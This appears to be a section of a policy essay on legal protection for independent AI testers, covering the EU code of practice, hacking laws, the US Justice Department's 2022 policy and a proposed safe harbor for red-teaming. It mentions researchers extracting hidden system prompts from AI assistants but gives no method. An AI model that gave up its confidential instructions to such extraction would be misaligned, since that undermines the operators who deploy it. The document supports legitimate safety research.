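Developers that signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, include OpenAI and Anthropic. They agreed to give some independent evaluators free access to their models, including the versions with the fewest safeguards and the models' hidden reasoning. The code allows exceptions, and developers choose the evaluators using criteria they publish. The access is for assessing the risks of the model itself, so the code doesn't extend it to a firm that wants to use the model to test a hospital's network.

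Britain appears to have no law on who may use a less restricted model. Its AI Security Institute tests models in cooperation with developers, which helps the government understand the models but doesn't give it the power to decide which researchers may use them.

### Legal protection for people who test AI services

Extracting a hidden prompt usually requires only an ordinary account. People who do it can still lose that account or face a lawsuit, whatever model they used. The legal risks come from hacking laws, which punish unauthorised access to computers, and from the terms of service they accepted.

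In 2022 the US Department of Justice told its prosecutors not to bring charges under the main federal hacking law for good-faith security research. This protection is valuable, but the department can withdraw it, and companies can still sue. The policy concerns research into security flaws, so a researcher studying whether a shop's AI assistant steers customers towards more expensive products might not qualify. The British Parliament passed the Computer Misuse Act in 1990 without a specific defence for good-faith research.

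In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed that AI companies promise not to sue researchers, or suspend their accounts, for research that follows agreed rules on disclosure. The promise about accounts may matter more in practice, because a company can suspend an account with almost no effort, and doing so can end a project the same day. Signatories to the EU code make a similar promise to the evaluators they choose, who must not misuse personal data or disrupt the service. That promise doesn't cover a freelance researcher who finds a leak without an invitation.

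A promise from the AI company would also leave a shop that uses its model free to sue. A researcher who extracts the prompt of the shop's assistant has dealt with both businesses, and the shop may be angrier than the AI company. AI companies could reduce this risk by requiring firms that build on their models to publish a policy for good-faith testers. The policy should say what researchers may test, what to do if a customer's details appear, and how long to wait before publishing. Researchers would still need this guidance if they had access to a stronger model.
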